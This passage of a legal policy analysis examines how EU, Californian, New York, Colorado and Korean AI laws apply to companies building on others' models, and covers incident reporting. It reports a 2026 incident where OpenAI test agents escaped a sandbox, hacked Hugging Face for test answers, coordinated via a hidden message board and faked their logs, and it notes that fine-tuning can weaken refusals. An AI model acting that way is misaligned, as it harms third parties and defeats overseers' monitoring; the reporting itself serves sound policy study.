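If the integrator does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the base model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP when it does not. The invented company's base model falls in the second group, so the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the company would reach with 150 billion tokens instead of 4.9 trillion. A developer that keeps its token count secret can therefore make the threshold about 33 times lower for companies that build on its model.

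When an integrator fine-tunes a rented model through the developer's API, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights, which the developer usually keeps, may be an important factor.

An integrator that becomes a provider in this way has limited duties. It must document its changes and the new training data, but not the whole model, and appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. The duties are much heavier if the base model poses systemic risk, because the integrator must then notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk requirements for its version. These duties can apply even if the integrator keeps the model in-house, because the guidelines also cover internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies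 not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope.

An integrator can even become a model's provider without training anything. The Commission considers the integrator the provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the integrator builds the model into a product sold there anyway. The invented company sells to a European hospital group, so it should check its base model's licence for such an exclusion. If it overlooked one, it would probably breach the licence and be required by EU law to summarise training data it has never seen.

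### Whose compute counts in American law

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and an integrator fine-tunes that model with 4.4 × 10²¹ more. Whether the integrator is a frontier developer under SB 53 depends on how two of the law's definitions are read together. The definition of a frontier model counts the compute for "the original training run" and for any changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold.

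On one reading, the original compute counts no matter who used it, so the integrator is a frontier developer because it has trained a model whose total compute is above 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* both describe the threshold as including the original training and later fine-tuning. That description also fits the other reading when a single company does all the training, so it does not show which reading is correct. A better argument for this reading is that it prevents evasion. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but does not mention adding up their compute, so two affiliates might otherwise split a training run and both stay below the threshold. Courts must also interpret the Act liberally in line with its purposes.

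On the other reading, only the integrator's own compute counts, and 4.4 × 10²¹ is less than one twenty-thousandth of the threshold. The words "the person has used" support this reading. They would add little if the original developer's compute counted, because the definition already covers anyone who has trained a frontier model. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law redundant. However, the words could instead be meant to cover a company that has started training but has not yet used that much compute. The legislature's stated aims support this reading more clearly. It wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and it said that further legislation might be needed if such companies' models became dangerous.

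The second reading seems stronger. Under the first, anyone who fine-tuned a large enough model, even a hobbyist with a rented server and a few hundred examples, would count as a frontier developer. California's lawmakers had also considered a clearer rule in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and SB 53 has no such threshold.

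New York copied both definitions but left out California's findings about smaller companies, so the case for the second reading is somewhat weaker there. The amendment also made the choice between the readings matter more. Under the original test, an integrator with billions in revenue that spent $7,500 on fine-tuning was clearly not a large developer, because it had not spent $100 million on training. Under the revenue test, it would be one if the first reading prevailed. Airbnb and DoorDash, which both have revenue far above $500 million, could then count as large developers if they fine-tuned a model of that size.

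Officials in both states could resolve the question. New York's supervisory office may write rules to implement the Act. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider how easily a company can tell in advance whether they apply to it. Under the first reading, an integrator often could not tell, because it would need to know how much compute the original developer had used.

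The laws don't cover the invented company on either reading, because training its base model took only about 3% of the compute threshold. Even with a larger base model, its revenue would be too low for the heavier duties and civil penalties to apply. The laws may still affect it indirectly. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, a law firm's summary of the Act as it stood before the amendment, predicted that most businesses would encounter it through checks on their suppliers.

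### The case for leaving integrators out

The most practical objection to regulating integrators as frontier developers is the burden it would place on regulators and companies. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 within 2023. A regulator would struggle to supervise so many companies, and some would ignore the rules if they expected no enforcement. Compliance is also a greater burden for small companies, so the rules could leave the market to large ones. Safety work might get worse if thousands of companies without the necessary expertise had to write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

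Most integrators also add little dangerous capability. The invented company's refund agent can move money, but it is no better at designing a pathogen than the model it runs on. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them Google DeepMind researchers, argue in *Position* that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do. They doubt that requiring integrators to adopt frontier safety practices beyond what existing laws demand would be feasible or useful.

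The original developers could do more instead, since their fixes reach all their customers. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could test how their models behave after likely modifications, leave a safety margin for unforeseen improvements, and check the identity of customers who want to fine-tune. Many of these measures are impractical once anyone can download the weights. If the rules are too strict, developers may forbid modification, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that they are watching for misuse.

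Williams and colleagues also found few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete damage, though they note that it is hard to prove a modification was the cause. They recommend voluntary guidance for integrators for now, with close monitoring to learn whether direct regulation is needed.

### The case for covering some of them

Integrators can weaken safeguards with very little compute. Cao and colleagues weakened some models' refusals with 1,600 harmless examples. At 500 tokens each, those examples total 800,000 tokens, about one part in 18 million of the training data for the invented company's base model. A change that small would never reach the one-third threshold. The EU guidelines leave a little room to act anyway, because compute is only an indicator and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. But the Commission's FAQ describes the one-third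 figure as the specific condition, so integrators are unlikely to expect enforcement below it.

Compute thresholds also miss improvements that require no training. Goemans and colleagues call these "non-model gains" and describe three current kinds:

- Inference gain comes from letting a model do more computation while it answers, for example by producing many attempts and combining them. With one such method, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini.
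- Systems gain comes from tools, instructions and other software around the model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software.
- Asset gain comes from things that the original developer did not have when it tested the model, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

Williams and colleagues cite a study in which most techniques for improving a model after its main training raised benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

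None of the three laws counts an added tool toward its compute threshold. For "other material modifications", SB 53 counts only the compute they use, and connecting a model to a debugger uses no training compute. The earlier California bill went further, defining "post-training modification" to include giving a model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software.

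*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) concludes that compute thresholds cannot account for agents, and that regulators should consider autonomy, tool use and where a system operates. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested, describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and mentions the number of users as another possible measure. A threshold based on users would cover some large integrators that never train a model, but it would also cover popular products that pose little danger.

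The main objection is that the base model still limits what tools can achieve. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known examples, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as cheap and widely available models improve, more people will be able to get dangerous results from them, even if the most capable systems still need a frontier model. They don't estimate how much of recent progress came from improvements outside the model, and they call for better ways to measure it. Google DeepMind would also benefit if other companies took on part of the responsibility, although the paper says developers should continue their own safety work.

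Both papers propose covering only some integrators, but they use different criteria. Goemans and colleagues focus on systems that are significantly more capable than their base model, especially at coding, AI research or cybersecurity. The company that built such a system is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility, and could run evaluations and add safeguards as model developers do. The refund agent would not qualify. But suppose another of the company's agents searches a federal agency's software for security flaws, using a debugger and the agency's unpublished records of past attacks. The company could test the agent and the rented model alone on the same tasks. If the agent found many more flaws, the company would have to manage a capability that the model's developer had never tested. There is no agreed threshold for a significant difference, and regulators would also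 have to find the few relevant companies among thousands.

Williams and colleagues base coverage on the modification. An integrator would be covered if the original model is already regulated and the integrator either has intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way or has other reasons to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk. It would have to register with a regulator and show either that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk.

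The word "knowingly" could discourage companies from checking whether they have weakened safeguards by accident. If the invented company tests its fine-tuned model and finds that it answers a third of harmful requests, it knows that the safeguards have changed and may have to register. A competitor that never runs the test might avoid the duty, unless a regulator could show that it had other reasons to suspect a problem. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by requiring every company that fine-tunes a regulated model to run a basic refusal test before release and keep the results.

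## Laws for companies that deploy AI

A second group of laws regulates AI by its use, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model. A company can therefore face heavier duties for a small model that ranks job applicants than for a frontier model that drafts advertisements. These laws cover both the systems the invented company sells and those it uses itself. In 2026, however, the EU postponed most of its use-based duties, and Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one before the original took effect.

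### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product.

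One customer may buy systems that are high-risk for different reasons. Suppose the invented company sells its customer, a European hospital group, a tool that ranks applications for nursing jobs and another that recommends drug doses. The ranking tool is high-risk because of its use in employment. The dosing tool probably is too, because EU law generally treats software that guides treatment as a medical device.

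Most of the bank's other systems are not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III of the Act includes credit scoring but not refunds, so the bank's refund agent is not high-risk even if it pays out thousands of dollars a day.

### When an integrator is a provider, a deployer or both

The provider of a system develops it, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work roughly as follows:

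| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, checks the data, writes the technical documentation and assesses whether the system conforms to the Act | Assesses the effect on people's rights, if it is a public body or uses the system to score credit, among other cases |
| Performance | Declares the system's accuracy and makes it robust and secure | Follows the instructions and checks that the data it enters are relevant |
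| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns trained staff who have the authority to do so |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
| After release | Monitors the system, corrects faults and reports serious incidents | Monitors the system and warns the provider about risks |
| People affected | Gives the deployer the information it needs | Tells workers and others that it uses the system on them |

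For most stand-alone systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body.

When the invented company sells the ranking tool to the hospital group, it is the provider and the hospital group is the deployer. If the company buys a rival's tool to choose among applicants for its European office, it is only a deployer. If it uses its own tool there, it is both, and must do everything in the table that applies to it. It would also become a provider by putting its name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifying one.

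A customer can also become a provider. If the hospital group starts ranking job applicants with a general assistant that the company sold it for drafting letters, it has changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that the original provider must then supply technical documentation, a description of known limits and failures, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so integrators have good reason to include that restriction in every contract.

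Excluding high-risk uses in the contract may not be enough to keep an assistant out of the high-risk class. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A provider could not rely on terms of service that exclude hiring if its instructions explain how to compare CVs.

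The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model or component for it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the model under an open licence. Integrators can therefore claim information that they often cannot get under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. It is hard to see how this would work in practice, because an integrator that downloads an open-weight model may never have contact with its developer.

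### Where the division fails for agents

An agent's behaviour depends heavily on where it works and who uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money in the first trial, partly because employees talked it into steep discounts. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

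Deployers often decide which tools an agent can use, what permissions it has and where it runs. Yet Gardhouse and colleagues find that deployers' only duties related to a high-risk agent's performance are to monitor it and keep logs. The provider must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, but only for risks it can reasonably reduce through design or by giving technical information. If a customer connects an agent to an outdated database and its payment system, it may be unclear whether anyone has a duty to prevent the resulting errors.

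The developer of the base model cannot fill this gap because it does not know which tools the agent will have. It must give integrators a "good understanding" of the model's abilities and limits, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a few general warnings might satisfy this duty and that integrators have few ways to demand more.

Measuring performance is also difficult. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which is easy to check for a system that labels images. But an agent that allocates scarce housing aid has to weigh need, fairness and local policy, and there may be no single correct decision to check its choice against. The robustness requirement fits agents better, but the Act mostly explains it as resistance to technical faults. Its examples are backups and fail-safe plans, and a backup would not have prevented a mistake like Claude giving away the PlayStation.

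The criticism that deployers have only light duties applies best to business platforms on which customers configure their own agents. It applies less well to the refund agent, because the invented company and the bank set its tools and limits together. If that agent were high-risk, the provider's duties would cover much of the work of setting them. The larger gap for integrators is that the duties in the table apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues concentrate on high-risk agents that run on a model with systemic risk. The refund agent is not high-risk, so neither the company nor the bank has any of those duties.

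### The 2026 delay and the duties that already apply

The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest (Euronews, 2025). It wanted the exact date to depend on when standards and other support were ready, but the final Omnibus law sets fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

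| Duty or ban | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
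| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, a year later than planned |

The invented company therefore already has duties to the hospital group's patients and staff. If its chatbot answers patients' questions about appointments, the company must design it so that patients know they are not writing to a person. The new ban on intimate images also applies to integrators that never intended to produce them. It covers any image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images without major technical changes, unless the provider has adequate safeguards, such as filters and abuse detection.

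From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The Omnibus now requires them only to support their staff's learning, and states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Many systems will get more time to meet the high-risk rules than the table suggests. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system on the EU market before 2 December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The Omnibus makes clear that this applies to a type of system rather than to each copy separately, so the company could sell its ranking tool to one private hospital in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to others for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

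This exemption could discourage improvements, because a significant change to the design would end it. A company might put off replacing an old base model that treats some applicants unfairly, since the replacement could bring the whole system under the new rules. It is also unclear whether the exemption would still apply if the developer of a rented model updated the model without the company's involvement.

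### The size limit for small mid-cap companies

The Omnibus extended several reliefs for small and medium-sized companies to a new category, the small mid-cap. According to Orrick, a company qualifies if it has outgrown the small and medium-sized category, employs fewer than 750 people and has either annual turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet total of no more than €129 million. It may use a simplified form for its technical documentation, faces lower maximum fines and gets priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under an authority's supervision.

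The invented company does not qualify because it has 900 staff, and the limit is fewer than 750. Its revenue of $300 million is also far above the turnover limit, though a company that meets the staff limit could exceed the turnover limit and still qualify through its balance sheet.

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for larger companies and whichever is lower for smaller ones. Three per cent of the company's revenue is $9 million, so it could be fined up to €15 million, while a small mid-cap with the same revenue could be fined no more than $9 million. The company does keep one advantage, because the Act requires every provider's quality management to be proportionate to its size.

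### Colorado's repeal and replacement

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024. It was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating unlawfully in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. After complaints from industry and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, legislators replaced it with a law on "automated decision-making technology", SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* and Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*, both summaries by law firms, describe what the legislators dropped:

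- the duty of developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination;
- mandatory risk-management programmes;
- impact assessments;
- reports to the attorney general about discrimination.

The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on disclosure and appeals instead. Suppose the invented company sells a loan-scoring tool to the bank, which uses it for customers in Colorado. The company, as the developer, must tell the bank the tool's purpose, its known limits, the categories of data used to train it (as far as the company knows), and how staff should monitor it and review its results. The bank, as the deployer, must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant may correct a wrong income figure, though not the score itself, and may ask for a review by a trained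 person with authority to reverse the decision. The bank must grant the review as far as is commercially reasonable.

The law has no exemption for small companies (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It largely exempts health-care companies covered by federal privacy law, however, and excludes tools for preventing fraud.

#### When a tool influences a decision

The law covers a tool only if its output "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general is writing rules on what this means. The October draft presumes material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. A bank could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its loan officer had independently reviewed substantial information.

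Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because an officer may reach the same result as an accurate tool without relying on it. That is true, but only the bank has the records to show what the officer did, and without the presumption it could claim in every case that the officer decided independently. The bank could rebut the presumption more easily if it had officers record their view before they see the score.

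California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover less. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only if a system makes a significant decision without human involvement, and only to businesses above certain limits, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. If the loan officer understands the score, analyses the other relevant information and can change the result, the bank's tool falls outside California's rules but may still fall under Colorado's.

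#### Integrators in the chain

An August draft of the Colorado rules added a category that fits some integrators, the "midstream developer". Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, describes this as a company that builds someone else's decision-making tool into its own product and supplies that product to others. A midstream developer would have to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on. This requirement would help the invented company if it bought a ready-made scoring component, but probably not if it built the scoring tool on a general language model. The law exempts developers who do not know that someone has used their component for such decisions, so in the second case the company might have to write the documentation with little help from the model's maker.

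If an AI tool discriminates unlawfully, courts divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their fault. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. This rule protects smaller integrators, because a large bank might otherwise insist that its supplier cover every claim.

#### The court order that pauses enforcement

The new law will probably start without enforcement. xAI asked a federal court to block the 2024 law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case, arguing that a duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In April the state attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and the court ordered the attorney general's office not to enforce the law or any replacement passed in the same session. The order covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules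 on xAI's upcoming request for a preliminary injunction (a temporary ban on enforcement).

Law firms disagree about when xAI must file that request. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 28 days from the new law, which gives a deadline of 11 June. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* count 28 days from the adoption of final rules. The later date seems more likely because Squire Patton Boggs gives the order's wording more fully. The rules were still a draft at the public hearing on 26 October. If the attorney general adopted them on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file, and the pause would last until two weeks after the ruling.

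As the order is worded, the attorney general could not later punish violations from that period either, and individuals cannot sue under the law. But the Department of Justice's argument looks weaker against the new law, since legislators removed the duty the department challenged.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea regulates both uses of AI and large models in one law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Its "high-impact" class, similar to the EU's high-risk class, covers AI that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loan decisions. A company that offers such a system must manage its risks, have people supervise it, protect users, keep records, and be able to explain its results as far as technically feasible. Companies must also tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact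 or generative AI.

These duties apply to companies that develop AI and to those that build products or services with other companies' AI, so they cover integrators. A hospital that only uses a finished tool in its own work generally counts as a user and has far fewer duties than a deployer has in the EU.

The Act separately requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life if the system was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets further criteria. The compute threshold is about the same as in California and New York, and the invented company is just as far below it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For the invented company, losing a Korean customer would probably cost more than the fine.

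### Whether the delays make sense

The EU waited mainly because the technical standards were late. Standards turn a phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into tests that a company can carry out. A provider can comply without them, but it has to guess what the authorities will accept, and a wrong guess may mean repeating the work for every product. This is hardest for smaller companies, which have fewer sales over which to spread the cost. The EU also noted that governments had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act requires, and that compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

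Crenshaw makes a similar argument about Colorado, where businesses may see the final rules only shortly before the law takes effect. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the law's effective date, and complained that the attorney general had published no estimate of the costs. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and that offer does not bind it later. But Byte Back notes that the core duties have been in the statute since May, so companies could start preparing before the details were settled.

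One argument against delay is that the people these systems assess, such as rejected applicants, often cannot tell that software played a part. Discrimination and privacy laws still apply in the meantime, but people who do not know about the software will have trouble using those laws. Fewer than half of the enterprises in HFS Research's survey measured bias and fairness. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other advocacy groups urged Colorado in October to strengthen its rules.

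The EU also postponed more than its main reason justifies. A hospital can tell job applicants that software ranks them, keep the logs for six months and put a trained person in charge without a technical standard. The Omnibus moved these deployer duties to the same late dates as the technical requirements for providers. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for the simpler duties and postponed only the rest.

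Cost is a better argument for the reliefs than for a general delay. A company with billions in revenue gets the same 16 extra months for its stand-alone systems as a start-up, and the exemption for systems already on the market may most benefit large companies with many established products. The delay could have given lawmakers time to adapt the rules to agents, but the Omnibus did little to address the problems Gardhouse and colleagues describe, apart from the help that original providers must give. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies that prepared on time will have paid costs that their competitors avoided, and those competitors will have a reason to ask for another delay.

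## How incidents at integrators are reported and recorded

Until more of these rules take effect, integrators largely decide for themselves whom to tell when a product fails. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no general US law requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour before it has caused concrete harm. There is also no agreed definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim (2026) use a working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that covers both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

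### From a failure to a public record

Suppose the invented company runs a booking agent for the European hospital group on its rented model. The agent sends reminders, reads patients' replies and cancels appointments that patients no longer want. One Sunday night the model's developer updates it. The new version treats a missing reply as a cancellation, and by Monday morning the agent has cancelled 1,200 appointments and offered the free times to people on the waiting list. The agent had permission to cancel any appointment, and nobody had limited how many it could cancel in one night.

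An incident can be reported only after someone notices it. A receptionist finds that three patients have arrived for appointments that are no longer in the calendar, and assumes that a colleague made a mistake. Other patients read the cancellation message and book again. If the agent had cancelled 12 appointments instead of 1,200, the hospital might never have found out.

Tracing the failure to the AI takes more work. Unless the agent has its own identity, the calendar won't show that it made the cancellations, and the company's engineers need the logs to see that the cancellations began with a new model version. Without these records, the hospital would file the event as a scheduling problem, and anyone who later searched its files for AI failures would miss it.

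The company's lawyers then decide whether any law requires a report. If none does, the company has good commercial reasons to tell only the hospital. Hoefer points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details help others prevent similar failures, but they are also useful to anyone who wants to sue the company.

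The model's developer could warn its other customers if it knew about the failure. It may have records of the requests that passed through its API, including the agent's commands to the calendar, but these do not show that the patients still wanted their appointments. If the company had downloaded the model instead, the developer would have no records and might not know that the company uses it. A hosting company would have some of the traffic, but it would not know what the patients wanted either.

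Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on press coverage, which depends on a patient or an employee talking to a journalist. A failure that the hospital and the company settle between themselves will therefore probably never appear in these databases.

Frontier developers have also been slow to tell the people affected. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that its agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery would have made little difference.

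### What counts as an incident in law

The text of SB 53, which the research archive AGORA reproduces in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
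- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring it out. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories in an earlier version of the bill to incidents that actually cause harm.

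The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the four categories almost word for word but shortens the deadline. Fischer and Presta report that an Illinois law, SB 315, will use essentially the same definition and New York's deadline from the start of 2027.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers smaller incidents because it applies to high-risk systems, whatever model they run on. A single death or serious harm to one person's health is enough to require a report.

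| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What they report | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
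| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened | 15 days after the provider becomes aware |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The same | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority |
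| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | With the postponed high-risk rules, from December 2027 |

In both California and New York, a report of imminent danger goes to the police or another suitable authority. Neither state publishes individual reports. California must produce an annual anonymised summary from January 2027 and New York from January 2028, but integrators will not be able to learn from these summaries which model failed.

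The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets causation broadly. If a system wrongly classes a patient as low-risk and a doctor therefore misses an illness, the system has indirectly caused the harm. Hospitalisation or a longer hospital stay counts as serious harm to health. The draft is narrower on fundamental rights, and would require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment tool excludes people by ethnicity.

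Deployers must also report serious incidents. A hospital that identifies one must tell the provider immediately, which under the draft means within 24 hours, and then tell the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the hospital takes on the provider's reporting duties.

The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. The draft's examples include software updates and new configurations. An integrator will usually want to restore the previous version at once, so it needs a way to copy the logs and settings first. If it rents the model, it may be unable to preserve the faulty version.

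Other EU laws take precedence for some systems. If the company's dosing tool injures a patient, the medical device rules govern the report, and Article 73 requires an additional report only for infringements of fundamental rights. The draft applies the same limit to financial companies that already report major computer failures under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. This avoids some duplicate reporting, but no single authority will receive reports of all serious AI incidents.

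### The breach of Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test. They then broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

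Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a hidden message board that agents had set up, about 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

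At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out two of the four categories, and there was no sign of catastrophic damage, which ruled out a third. The remaining category is deception. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED writes that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking. The faked logs might therefore qualify if they also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacked a company without instructions, which is arguably evidence of such a risk, though the law does not explain how to judge it.

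The state office told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said the earlier bill Newsom vetoed would have covered the breach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which separately receives reports from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Fischer and Presta write that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention hacking, though the Commission's non-binding guidelines for general-purpose models include cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*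 (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The public learned much about the breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI both chose to publish. OpenAI also let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. SB 53 did not require Hugging Face, which noticed the breach first, to report it. Hugging Face could have reported voluntarily, since Cal OES invites confidential reports from the public on the state's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the office is required to review only the reports that developers send.

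### Who must hear about the cancelled appointments

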